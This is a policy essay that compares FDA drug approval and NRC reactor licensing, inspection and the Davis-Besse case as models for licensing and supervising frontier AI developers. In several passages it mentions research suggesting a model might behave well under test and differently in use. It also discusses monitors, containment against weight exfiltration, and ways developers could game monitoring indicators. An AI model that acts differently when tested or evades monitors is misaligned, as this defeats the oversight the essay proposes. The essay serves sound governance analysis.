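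Drug approval presupposes **an identifiable firm**, and frontier AI comes closer to meeting this condition than any of the others. Training a leading model costs so much that few companies attempt it, and officials know who they are. When the Trump administration wanted a version of Mythos withdrawn in 2026, it could go straight to Anthropic. Many more companies build products on top of a model, and they often lack the staff and information to test it properly. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so it may have users no agency can identify.

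Drug approval presupposes that risks can be measured. Reviewers know where to look for most trouble. For liver damage, for instance, they have standard measures and decades of data on what it leads to. With AI, officials may be unable to attach a probability to a known danger, and there may be dangers that nobody has imagined. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to stress tests in finance, which failed before 2008 because they did not include a large enough fall in house prices. They also cite research suggesting that an advanced model, unlike a molecule, might behave well under test and differently in use.

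**Observable testing.** A drug trial is hard to hide or invent because it involves hospitals, ethics boards and an entry in the FDA's files. An AI developer can run tests on its own computers and withhold the bad results. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report certain test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and neither the voluntary federal channel nor the California and New York laws require a developer to let officials watch its tests. Congress could meet much of this condition by passing a law that gives officials access to the tests.

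Drug approval presupposes that regulators can observe development. A company that sold an unapproved drug would struggle to find customers, since insurers would not pay for it and few doctors would prescribe it. Frontier AI has no such check, but large training runs use so much computing power that the firms supplying it could report them. These reports become less reliable as developers find ways to train or improve models with less computing power. They also would not show whether a company was using a model internally without offering it for sale.

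**Enforceability.** An American agency could punish a domestic developer that broke the rules, but it would have little power over a laboratory abroad. Strict rules might even lead developers to move work overseas. Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters more for AI than for drugs because harm from a model could spread so widely. They take some comfort from the history of drug regulation, in which European regulators were once more lenient but later moved towards American standards.

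Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the most serious of these problems. Yet they insist that their argument is not "an impossibility result". Regulation itself created many of the conditions that help the FDA. The law created the category of investigational drug, for example, and trial methods developed alongside the agency's demands. They suggest that lighter rules, such as compulsory reporting, could produce similar learning for AI. They admit that time is the weak point, because drug regulation took most of a century to develop and the worst AI accidents might leave no opportunity to learn from them.

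AI Now, by contrast, thinks FDA-style approval best fits particular applications, because officials can test whether a product does a stated job safely. It suggests that financial regulation, which addresses risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for the general-purpose models that underlie them.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already regulates some AI as medical devices. According to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), the agency had authorized more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices by July 2025, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Their makers often want to retrain the software, and a full review of every significant change would be slow. The FDA therefore proposed the predetermined change control plan in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

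A company submits the plan along with its application to sell the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The maker of a program that examines skin lesions might plan to retrain it on new images every six months. Its protocol would specify where the images come from, how the company will test each new version, and what score a version must reach. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company doesn't have to file again to release a version that passes. Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has accepted such plans for devices on all three of its routes to market.

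A frontier developer could write a similar plan for routine updates, naming a set of tests for dangerous capabilities and the results that would require it to return to the regulator. The developer would then not have to file a new application every few weeks, and the agency's staff would have less work. Staffing is a real concern, since the FDA's workforce was nearly 15% smaller in September 2025 than in 2023.

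A change plan can only cover changes within the device's intended use, so the skin program cannot start reading heart scans under its plan. A general-purpose model has no such boundary, and the most worrying changes are new abilities that its developer did not plan for. Sandalow and colleagues observe that generative AI is hard to evaluate even before sale, because it has so many possible applications and its output varies. Change plans could therefore make AI updates easier to approve, but only if a regulator first found a substitute for intended use.

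### The cost of delay

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that the Trump administration was considering whether advanced AI models should be released only after they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an article written in response, argues against this kind of approval using the history of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. The FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure and angina. The article attributes thousands of deaths a year to these and related delays.

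This example illustrates the argument that the FDA has an incentive to delay approval. If it approves a dangerous drug, the victims are identifiable and the agency gets the blame, but patients who die waiting for a good drug rarely know that it might have saved them. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* adds that wrongful delay is not inherently self-correcting, because an unapproved drug produces no evidence comparable to the visible effects of a bad drug on the market.

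The logic is sound, but the estimates of deaths are less reliable. One well-known estimate, by the physician William Wardell, blamed the late arrival of another beta blocker for more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the claim plausible but note that it lacked a rigorous statistical method, and in 2007 they knew of no study that had confirmed or refuted it. Estimates of deaths from approving a dangerous drug call for the same caution. In a controversial memorandum, the FDA epidemiologist David Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths. These figures support the view that both kinds of error can kill on a large scale, but they don't establish a precise trade-off between the two.

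Carpenter and his colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before its review deadlines had more safety problems afterwards than drugs approved at other times. The rushed drugs had not looked especially risky beforehand, as Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) explains, and the researchers blamed the deadlines that came with user fees. The FDA has responded to complaints about delay, including those of AIDS patients, by accepting early measures such as tumour shrinkage in place of proof that patients live longer. That gets drugs to patients sooner but leaves more to be established by follow-up studies, which companies often finish late.

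For AI, the critics' best point is about speed. They contrast the 10 to 15 years it typically takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months a model stays current. The comparison exaggerates, because most of those years are spent on research and trials rather than waiting for the FDA. But even the FDA's standard ten-month review would use up much of a model's useful life, so an AI agency would have to work far faster. It would also have to consider the benefits lost by holding a model back. On the other hand, a dangerous model could injure people who never used it, whereas a harmful drug mainly injures those who take it, and no agency could recall an open-weight model.

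The article's other objections concern free speech and competition. It argues that compulsory approval of software that generates text might be an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Like Guha and colleagues, it also warns that compulsory approval would favour large companies, in this case over start-ups and universities. AI Now, which is far friendlier to regulation, agrees that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition. This effect does not require corruption. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) uses a mathematical model of approval to ask whether an agency that the industry has not captured might still protect larger firms.

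Supporters of approval can reply that the cost of training has already limited the frontier to a few rich companies, and that a high enough threshold would exempt small developers. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may work only in an industry with few enough firms for officials to keep track of. If so, AI would be harder to regulate this way if it became cheaper to develop and more companies competed, and an agency might come to prefer that the industry stay concentrated.

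## How nuclear plants are licensed in stages

A company needs the NRC's consent before it builds a reactor, which is a precedent for the permission that Carpenter and Ezell consider requiring before a large training run. Drug law offers no such precedent, because a drug company can make and study a new molecule in its laboratory without asking the FDA. The NRC's rules also limit how a company may alter its plant for as long as the plant runs.

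### Two licences or one

Under the traditional route, in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company first applies for a construction permit. It submits an environmental report and a preliminary safety analysis report, which covers the site, the proposed design and the accidents the plant must withstand. The design can be incomplete, as it could in 1954, but the company must identify the safety features that still need research and set out a programme to settle the open questions before construction ends.

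As the plant nears completion, the company applies for an operating licence. Its final safety analysis report describes the plant as built, along with operating limits, staff training and emergency plans. The NRC must find that construction is substantially complete, that the plant conforms to the application, and that the company can run it without endangering the public. The operators then load the fuel, test the reactor at low power and raise the power in steps.

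This route allowed a company to spend billions of dollars on a plant before it knew whether it could operate the plant. The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham plant in the 1980s at a cost of about $6 billion, but the plant never ran commercially. State and county officials refused to take part in emergency planning because they did not believe residents could evacuate Long Island in time.

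In 1989 the NRC added the combined licence, in Part 52, which authorizes construction and, subject to conditions, operation. The applicant must supply an essentially complete design before construction starts, and can save time by using a site or a standard design that the NRC has already approved. The licence lists inspections, tests and acceptance criteria, and the company must show that the finished plant meets all the criteria before it loads fuel. Because the NRC has already decided whether the design is safe, its review before operation is mainly about whether the plant matches the approved design.

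A builder that gets this early certainty has less freedom to change the design later. Units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia were the first reactors to go into service under combined licences, and their builders had to ask permission to depart from the most tightly controlled design information, called Tier 1. The NRC now suggests that some of those requests "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

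### The licensing basis

Each licensed plant has a licensing basis, the set of requirements and commitments that officials later judge it against. It includes the applicable regulations, the licence with its conditions and exemptions, the company's written promises to the NRC, and technical specifications, which set limits such as how long the reactor may run with a backup pump out of service. The longest document is usually the final safety analysis report, which the company must keep up to date. It describes the plant's equipment and procedures and gives the calculations showing that the plant would survive a defined set of accidents.

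Inspectors can therefore show a violation by comparing the plant with the record, without proving that the plant is dangerous. An AI developer's safety case could serve the same purpose if it named the version tested, the safeguards in place and the monitoring promised. If the developer later removed a safeguard, officials could show a violation without first arguing about whether the safeguard had mattered.

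### Changing a licensed plant

A reactor may run for 60 years, and its operator changes something almost every week. The regulation that sorts these changes is 10 CFR 50.59, whose current text appears in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator may go ahead without asking unless the change affects the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. It needs a licence amendment if the change would:

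- make an accident that the safety report already analyses more than minimally more frequent, or its consequences more than minimally worse;
- do the same to the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety;
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report;
- exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel;
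- depart from a method of calculation on which the safety analysis relies.

An operator can install a new cooling pump without NRC approval if the pump is as reliable as the old one and delivers water as quickly as the safety analysis assumes. The company's engineers only have to write up their reasoning first. But the operator must apply for a license amendment to run two independent safety systems on identical software, because a single bug could disable both, and the safety analysis did not consider a malfunction with that result. The company has to keep a written evaluation of every change it makes on its own authority and send the NRC a summary at least every two years.

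The NRC (1999) introduced the word "minimal" in a rulemaking. Previously, an operator needed approval for any change that raised an "unreviewed safety question", and even a tiny increase in the probability of an accident could count as one.

To get an amendment, the operator sends the NRC its proposal and supporting analysis. The agency publishes a notice, its staff review the request, and people the change could affect may ask for a hearing. If the staff find no significant hazard, the change can take effect before any hearing ends.

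The backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, limits when the NRC can impose new requirements on a licensed plant. The agency must normally first show that the change would substantially increase protection of the public and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can skip this test if the plant is breaking existing rules or if the change is necessary for adequate protection. The NRC relied on the second exception after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when it ordered American plants to prepare portable equipment for cooling reactors if they lost all power.

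### From reactors to AI models

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the NRC's separate permissions as one model for approving frontier AI. They discuss gates before training, before the publication of a model's weights (its trained parameters), and before access through an API, the connection that lets customers' software use a model on the developer's computers. Their list leaves out internal deployment. With that added, the sequence looks like this:

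| Permission | Closest nuclear step | Evidence a developer could supply | What would stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Begin a large training run** | Construction permit | Planned data and computing power, results from smaller models, security measures, a schedule of tests during training | Which abilities the model will have |
| **Use the model internally** | Loading fuel and testing at low power | Tests of the trained model, attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, limits on its tools and network access | Conduct over long tasks, and whether it behaves differently under test |
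| **Release it as a service** | Running at full power | Records of internal use, trials with selected customers, attacks on the safeguards against misuse | Uses that customers invent and scaffolding that they add |
| **Publish its weights** | None | Tests in which experts remove the safeguards and retrain the model for harmful tasks | Everything that anyone later does to it |

Before training, officials could judge the developer and its precautions, but they would have no model to examine. Results from smaller models help developers forecast how accurately a larger one will predict text, but they are a poorer guide to which skills it will acquire. A rule the NRC finalized in October 2026 suggests how officials might use such results. Companies may support a commercial application with test data from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors, but Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes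 Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that they must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. A developer could likewise identify how its smaller models differ from the larger one, but the difference in scale is what makes the larger model hard to predict.

Mark and Scher want developers to make a safety case for a model's release before development begins. A developer could not complete that case while the model's abilities are unknown, but it could make a narrower case that it will keep the model contained during training and stop at set points to test it. This would resemble the research programme in a nuclear construction permit, which lets a project start while some safety questions are open.

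The gate before internal use would come as soon as there is a finished model to test. It would also cover harm that does not depend on a release, such as theft of the model or damage it does through its access to the company's systems. Mark and Scher borrow the NRC's idea of built-in accident prevention, giving as examples keeping a model off outside networks and stopping anyone from copying it out. Such measures have to be in place by this stage. Testing a model is hard to separate from using it, because a developer must run a model to test it. Nuclear operators handle a similar difficulty by raising power gradually, and an AI regulator could likewise limit the number of copies, the tools they can reach and the staff who can use them.

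With a hosted service, the developer can still watch for misuse, add safeguards or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends that control, so this last stage should require the strictest proof. Approval to offer a hosted service should not count as approval to publish the weights.

The nuclear parallel is weakest on design. Engineers choose a reactor's fuel, cooling and power output, then use well-tested physics to calculate how it will behave. An AI developer chooses the data, training method and computing power, but discovers many of the model's abilities only after training. The combined licence, though newer, is therefore a poor template, because a model could match its training plan exactly and still have a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw. The older two-step route fits better because the regulator judges safety again after the plant is built. Applying that route to AI would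 also bring back the Shoreham problem, since officials would be deciding whether a developer could use a model it had already spent heavily to train.

Most of the tests in 50.59 would be hard to transfer to AI because they compare a change with a list of accidents that engineers have already analysed, and nobody has a complete list for a general-purpose model. Almost any new skill would create the possibility of a different type of accident if the list were specific, and none would if it were vague. Even for reactors the list has gaps, as the Three Mile Island accident showed. The test about methods of calculation is more useful, because an AI version would stop a developer from quietly replacing a hard safety test with an easier one.

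In July 2026 the NRC proposed relaxing that test so that operators could change methods without prior approval if they adopted an acceptable programme for checking the accuracy of their simulations. Approving the programme instead of each method would suit AI, where tests soon go out of date. But nuclear engineers can check a simulation against physical experiments, while AI developers have no comparably settled way to confirm that a test would reveal a dangerous ability.

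An AI law would also have to define when training starts. The NRC has a similar problem defining "construction", and the July proposal would narrow the term to work that could affect a safety function, so that a company could start building the other parts of a plant sooner. An AI law could count training as starting when a developer builds the data centre, runs small experiments, starts the main run or gives an existing model another round of training. A developer could avoid a gate that covered only the main run by doing more of its training later.

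Mark and Scher themselves doubt that ordinary administrative procedure can keep pace with AI. The executive order of May 2025 gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a new reactor. That deadline was meant to be fast, but it is nearly twice the FDA's ten-month standard, which would already be too slow for AI.

### Did the NRC stifle nuclear construction?

Critics of licensing often point out that no new power reactor went from first application to commercial operation under the NRC, which opened in 1975, until Vogtle 3 in 2023. The agency licensed dozens of plants in that time, but their owners had applied before it existed.

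Regulation raised costs. Requirements changed while plants were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident, and builders had to redo finished work while paying interest on large loans. But the market had already collapsed. Growth in electricity demand slowed sharply after the oil embargo of 1973, interest rates rose, and by 1975 utilities were ordering only a handful of reactors a year. They later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The slump began before the NRC opened, so the agency could hardly have caused it, though its predecessor's rules may have contributed.

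Studies of construction costs also point to several causes. Eash-Gates and colleagues (*Joule*, 2020) used five decades of American data and found that indirect expenses, such as supervising labour, accounted for over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. These categories do not fully separate regulation from bad management, because a safety rule can create work for supervisors. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compared 349 reactors in seven countries and found much milder increases outside the United States, with costs falling in some places, including South Korea. Rising costs are therefore not inevitable. South Korea also had safety regulation, but it built similar designs repeatedly with experienced crews.

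Vogtle's two new reactors were licensed in 2012 but came into service about seven years late and cost around $35 billion in total, more than double the early estimate. Construction had begun before the detailed design was finished, suppliers delivered faulty modules, and the reactor's designer, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. The extra Tier 1 requests added to the overrun but do not account for most of it. France's Flamanville 3 reactor, under a different regulator, was 12 years late.

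Officials called the July 2026 proposal the "most comprehensive modernization of reactor licensing in decades", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The agency's draft analysis, summarized in NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, estimates that the agency and the industry would save a total of $1.86 billion before discounting, about a twentieth of the cost of Vogtle's two new reactors. This is a rough measure and may miss some of the value of faster construction, but it does not suggest that licensing rules are the main reason American reactors are expensive.

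The strongest criticism of the NRC is about rule changes in the middle of a project. An AI regulator could partly avoid this problem by setting its tests before a training run and applying most new tests only to the next model. It would still need an exception for serious dangers, like the one in the backfit rule, and would probably use it more often than the NRC does, because so much about a model is discovered late.

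### Reforms since 2024

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 directed the NRC to support wider use of nuclear power while keeping its safety role. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 demanded a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, including stricter limits on when the NRC may require design changes during construction.

One large reform, the Part 53 licensing framework that Congress requested in 2019, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It relies more on risk analysis and less on detailed rules written for conventional water-cooled reactors. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) stresses that Part 53 is optional and that companies can still use Parts 50 and 52. The October rule on demonstration reactors was the first major change to reactor regulations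 that the NRC completed under the executive order.

The July package, which is still a proposal, would double the term of renewed operating licences to 40 years and let operators use numerical risk estimates in 50.59 decisions. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in July that he expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. A September proposal would change how the agency sets new requirements for existing plants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The NRC also wants to drop the principle that companies should keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable, even below the legal limits. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (ABC News, 2026) describes that principle as 50 years old and used worldwide.

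Two of the final rules loosen safeguards that Congress imposed after the Detroit reactor dispute of 1956. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026) relaxes the procedure for mandatory licensing hearings. In November the agency announced a rule that has the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards focus on novel designs and significant safety issues. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman supporting the change.

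Some supporters of nuclear power are uneasy about how the NRC is making these changes. In the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules* (September 2026), the group's president, Judi Greenwald, welcomed many of the proposals but called for guardrails to protect public health. She also urged the NRC to publish the commissioners' votes and the drafts that staff send them.

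## How the NRC inspects reactors after licensing

Once a reactor is running, the NRC oversees it through the Reactor Oversight Process, a system of inspections and public ratings that began in April 2000. This part of nuclear regulation is closer to supervision than to licensing. Unlike most supervisors, the NRC specifies in advance how it will respond when a plant's ratings fall.

The Reactor Oversight Process replaced a more discretionary system, the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance. Roughly every two years, NRC managers graded each plant in broad areas such as operations and maintenance, relying largely on their own judgement. Poor grades could put a plant on a Watch List, but listing a plant did not commit the agency to any particular action. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years, according to *Reactor Oversight Process*,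 an article by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), NRC staff recall complaints that the old assessments were inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque.

### Indicators, inspections and residents

The NRC divides a plant's safety into seven cornerstones:

- *Initiating events*: preventing upsets, such as a sudden shutdown, that could start an accident.
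- *Mitigating systems*: keeping the pumps, generators and other equipment that respond to an accident ready to work.
- *Barrier integrity*: maintaining the fuel cladding, the cooling system and the containment building.
- *Emergency preparedness*: being able to respond if an accident happens.
- *Occupational radiation safety*: protecting the plant's workers.
- *Public radiation safety*: preventing harmful releases.
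- *Physical protection*: guarding against sabotage and intruders.

Human performance, the operator's programme for fixing problems, and workers' freedom to raise concerns affect all seven, so the NRC calls them cross-cutting.

Every quarter, operators report nearly 20 performance indicators. One counts sudden unplanned shutdowns, adjusted for hours of operation. Another tracks water leaking from the reactor's cooling system and turns from green to white when the leakage passes half the legal limit.

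Indicators cover only what someone has chosen to count, so the NRC also runs a baseline programme of inspections at every plant, however good its record. The programme took about 2,165 hours a year at each site in 2000 and just over 2,000 before the recent cuts. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices inspect areas such as engineering, radiation protection and security. Resident inspectors, at least two at each site, watch the control room, walk through the plant and read the operator's internal problem reports.

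This daily presence seems useful, judging by the NRC staff's figures. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings about how operators identify and fix problems, and 12 were serious enough to rate white. None of the 12 came from the special team that visited each plant every two years to look for such problems. Inspectors were more likely to make important findings during routine work or while following up selected problems.

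### From a finding to extra inspection

When inspectors find a fault, they use the significance determination process to give it a colour. For faults in a reactor's safety equipment, the colour depends on how much the fault added to the yearly probability of core damage, meaning severe overheating of the fuel. An increase of less than one in a million is green, one in a million to one in 100,000 is white, one in 100,000 to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red.

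Suppose a resident inspector learns that a backup cooling pump has failed a test, and traces the failure to a bearing that mechanics fitted wrongly 73 days earlier. The inspector first considers whether the operator could reasonably have prevented the mistake and whether it was more than minor. If both are true, a risk analyst uses the plant's probabilistic risk assessment, a model that combines the likelihood of various upsets with the chances that equipment and people will fail to cope. Suppose the model's estimate of the yearly probability of core damage is 2.0 in 100,000 with the pump working and 4.5 in 100,000 without it. The difference is 2.5 in 100,000, but the fault lasted only a fifth of a year, so the added risk is 0.5 in 100,000, which makes the finding white.

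The NRC sends the operator its preliminary rating, which the operator can dispute at a meeting or in writing. Once the rating is final, the agency looks up its response in a published table called the Action Matrix. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Nothing worse than green | Baseline inspections only |
| **2** | One or two whites | An extra inspection of the causes and the repairs |
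| **3** | One yellow, or three whites in related areas | A broader extra inspection |
| **4** | One red, several yellows, or a persistent Column 3 problem | An extensive inspection, with possible orders |
| **5** | Unacceptable performance overall | The plant may not operate |

The pump's operator moves to Column 2. Regional inspectors visit to check that the operator has found the real cause, looked for the same mistake in other pumps and made lasting repairs. The finding normally counts against the plant for four quarters. Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024) explains that regional offices handle Columns 2 and 3, while headquarters gets involved in Columns 4 and 5. The UCS says the matrix's great improvement over the Watch List is that it obliges the NRC to act.

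For security, radiation and emergency planning, the NRC assigns the colours mainly by decision rules, because a gap in a security fence or a botched evacuation drill cannot be rated by the probability of core damage.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a pineapple-sized cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked from a cracked tube and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining remained, and it was not designed to hold the pressure. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by Congress's auditors, calls this the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

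Under the new process, the plant had never received a rating worse than green. The leakage indicator would have turned white at 0.5 gallons a minute. After repairs in 1999, unexplained leakage ran at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons a minute, well above the plant's usual 0.06 but also well below that threshold. The crack behind the cavity probably leaked about 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the legal limit. Regulators had based that limit on what 1973 technology could detect, and it had little to do with how small a leak could destroy a vessel's lid.

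The NRC's own *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* calculated that the indicator would have turned white in 1999, had it existed then, because leakage briefly reached 0.8 gallons a minute. A white rating would have led to an extra inspection. But a faulty relief valve was causing most of that leakage, and inspectors might have accepted the valve as the whole explanation, much as they did at the time.

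Plenty of clues appeared outside the indicators. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers cleaned boric acid off the air coolers 28 times, which had seldom been necessary before. Filters on the radiation monitors kept clogging, and in 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide in them, which meant steel was corroding somewhere. During refuelling in April 2000, plant staff reported, with photographs, about 15 gallons of red-brown deposits around the vessel's lid. The senior resident inspector knew of boric acid on the lid but neither followed it up nor told his supervisor, because he thought it insignificant and expected the operator to deal with it. The NRC task force concluded that the residents had most, if not all, of the information needed to work out what was happening.

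Some of the NRC's practices made the clues easier to miss. Managers considered Davis-Besse a good performer and spent little time discussing it, and the regional office was short of staff. In 2001 an inspection team chose which problems to study from brief summaries, and the summary about the deposits left out their colour and quantity. From April 2000, inspectors could report only issues of more than minor significance, so they stopped reporting the leakage. The NRC had an optional procedure for inspecting boric acid corrosion, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years, and the agency cancelled it in 2001 for lack of use.

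The Reactor Oversight Process was only partly to blame. The corrosion had gone unnoticed for at least four years, and the plant had also earned high grades under the old system. But the NRC kept its mistaken view of the plant even after it adopted the new indicators.

The NRC also passed up a chance to find the damage sooner. After cracks turned up at another plant, it asked operators of vulnerable reactors to check for them by the end of 2001. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order, but then agreed to let the reactor run until mid-February. They estimated that the cracks raised the yearly probability of core damage by about one in 18,500, although their guidance for licence changes generally ruled out an increase above one in 100,000. Officials argued that the extra risk would last only seven weeks. The GAO's consultants thought the estimate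 too uncertain to be of much use, and officials involved in the decision disagreed about how much it had influenced them.

The NRC later rated the case red. It set up a special oversight panel, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, and kept the plant shut until March 2004. The shutdown cost FirstEnergy about $640 million, more than half of it for replacement power. The agency required closer examination of vessel lids, trained its inspectors to recognize boric acid corrosion, and told them to review all of an operator's problem reports and look for patterns over five years. It rejected the GAO's advice to develop a way to spot an early decline in an operator's approach to safety, arguing that this would draw it into managing the plants. But in 2006 it added aspects of safety culture to its cross-cutting areas.

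### A better record and fewer inspections

Reactor safety has improved by most measures since 2000. NRC staff report that the number of events each year that could have led to core damage has fallen by about 60%. Sudden shutdowns have roughly halved. The average yearly number of findings worse than green was about 70% lower from 2015 to 2024 than in the previous 15 years, partly because the security thresholds changed. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from inspection, since operators also modified their plants and improved maintenance.

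Green findings are a poorer guide, since regional offices differed widely in how many they recorded because inspectors disagreed about what counted as more than minor. The gap between regions peaked in 2013. Training in 2015 narrowed it, but NRC staff still considered the "more than minor" test too subjective.

The staff cited the improved record as a reason to inspect less. In July 2025 the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of checks in each procedure instead of an average. The commissioners approved much larger cuts on 25 March 2026. Together with the 2025 changes and separate security cuts, the staff's plan would reduce inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Emergency preparedness would lose 56% of its hours, security 48% and reactor safety 30%.

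In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the NRC's commissioners changed the staff's plan in two ways. They kept the team inspection of how operators fix problems, which the staff had wanted to fold into other work, but made the team smaller and its visits less frequent. They also ordered the new 175-hour engineering inspection every three years instead of every year, which averages about 58 hours a year, compared with 280 before.

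In April the commissioners voted to cut the resources for security inspections by about half, according to NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026). By 2028 operators will also take over from the agency in leading the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

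Some of the changes relate to the lessons of Davis-Besse. The staff's plan reduced the hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion and made the criteria for documenting a finding stricter. A finding must now usually involve some actual effect on the plant, and a problem that might make equipment less reliable in future counts as minor. Deposits on a vessel's lid might be hard to classify as an actual effect until somebody looked underneath them. Operators must still correct minor problems, but fewer will appear in public reports.

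The NRC staff acknowledged that smaller inspections might miss hidden faults and detect declining performance later. Region III, the office responsible for Davis-Besse, did not concur with the paper. Before the vote, an NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find."

In *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), the NRC maintains that the cuts will not compromise its oversight. That may be true, but plants built their good record under the heavier programme, so it cannot show how they will perform under a lighter one. The NRC plans to assess the results by December 2028 and may restore inspections if safety declines significantly. In a September letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked what level of performance would make the agency restore a requirement it had dropped.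 The March decision gives no figure, even though the NRC holds operators to published thresholds.

### An oversight process for AI

A legislature could require a licence for frontier models and also supervise developers after granting it. Licensing gives the NRC power over a reactor's operator, and the agency learns from inspections when to use that power. An AI licence could likewise require a developer to admit inspectors, give them its internal incident reports and let them watch safety tests. Davis-Besse suggests that these inspectors would also need quick access to specialists. The resident inspectors there saw the boric acid deposits, while people elsewhere in the agency knew what the acid could do to steel.

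An AI agency could also publish its own version of the Action Matrix. The matrix might call for a review of the cause after a minor lapse, a limit on new deployments after repeated lapses, and an order to stop using the model after a grave one. Developers would know what to expect, and officials would find it harder to overlook a favoured company's lapses or overreact to bad press.

The NRC's colour ratings would be much harder to copy for AI. Nuclear engineers agree that core damage is the outcome to avoid, and they have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail. AI has no single equivalent of core damage, and nobody has reliable failure rates for a model's safeguards. Those safeguards may also fail together, since one trick can sometimes defeat several. A claim that a lapse had raised the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000 would be little more than a guess.

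An AI agency could get round this problem as the NRC does for security, by writing decision rules. For example, a disabled monitor would be rated white if the model had no internet access and yellow if it did. These rules would rest on judgement, and a yellow for poor security might not represent the same danger as a yellow for poor testing, but they would let officials respond consistently while better measures were developed.

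Indicators could supply some of the evidence, but each of the obvious candidates is open to gaming:

| Candidate indicator | How a developer could game it | How inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious incidents, adjusted for how much people use the model** | Define "serious" narrowly, or stop looking for incidents | Compare the count with outside reports and raw records |
| **Monitoring coverage, the share of a model's actions that a monitor examines** | Leave internal use out of the total, or run a monitor that flags almost nothing | Insert known examples of bad behaviour and see how many the monitor catches |
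| **Time to halt a model** | Rehearse for the test, start the clock late, or leave out some copies | Hold unannounced drills that cover every copy the developer controls |
| **Overdue safety repairs** | Mark problems as solved without fixing the cause | Retest a sample of the closed cases |

Incident counts are the most likely of these to mislead, because a developer that improved its monitoring would probably find more incidents and look worse. An agency could use the count to decide where to look and penalize developers only for concealment. Time to halt is easier to measure, but it covers only the period after someone decides to act. At Davis-Besse, the corrosion went unrecognized for years, and workers found it only after FirstEnergy had shut the plant to look for cracks. A developer could likewise be able to halt a model quickly but leave a dangerous one running because nobody had understood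 the warnings. The measure would be useless for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.

The agency would also have to choose thresholds with little experience. The leakage limit shows the danger of basing a threshold on what instruments can measure instead of on what causes harm. Quarterly reporting would be too slow for models that change every few weeks, and a handful of developers would provide far less comparative data than the US reactor fleet.

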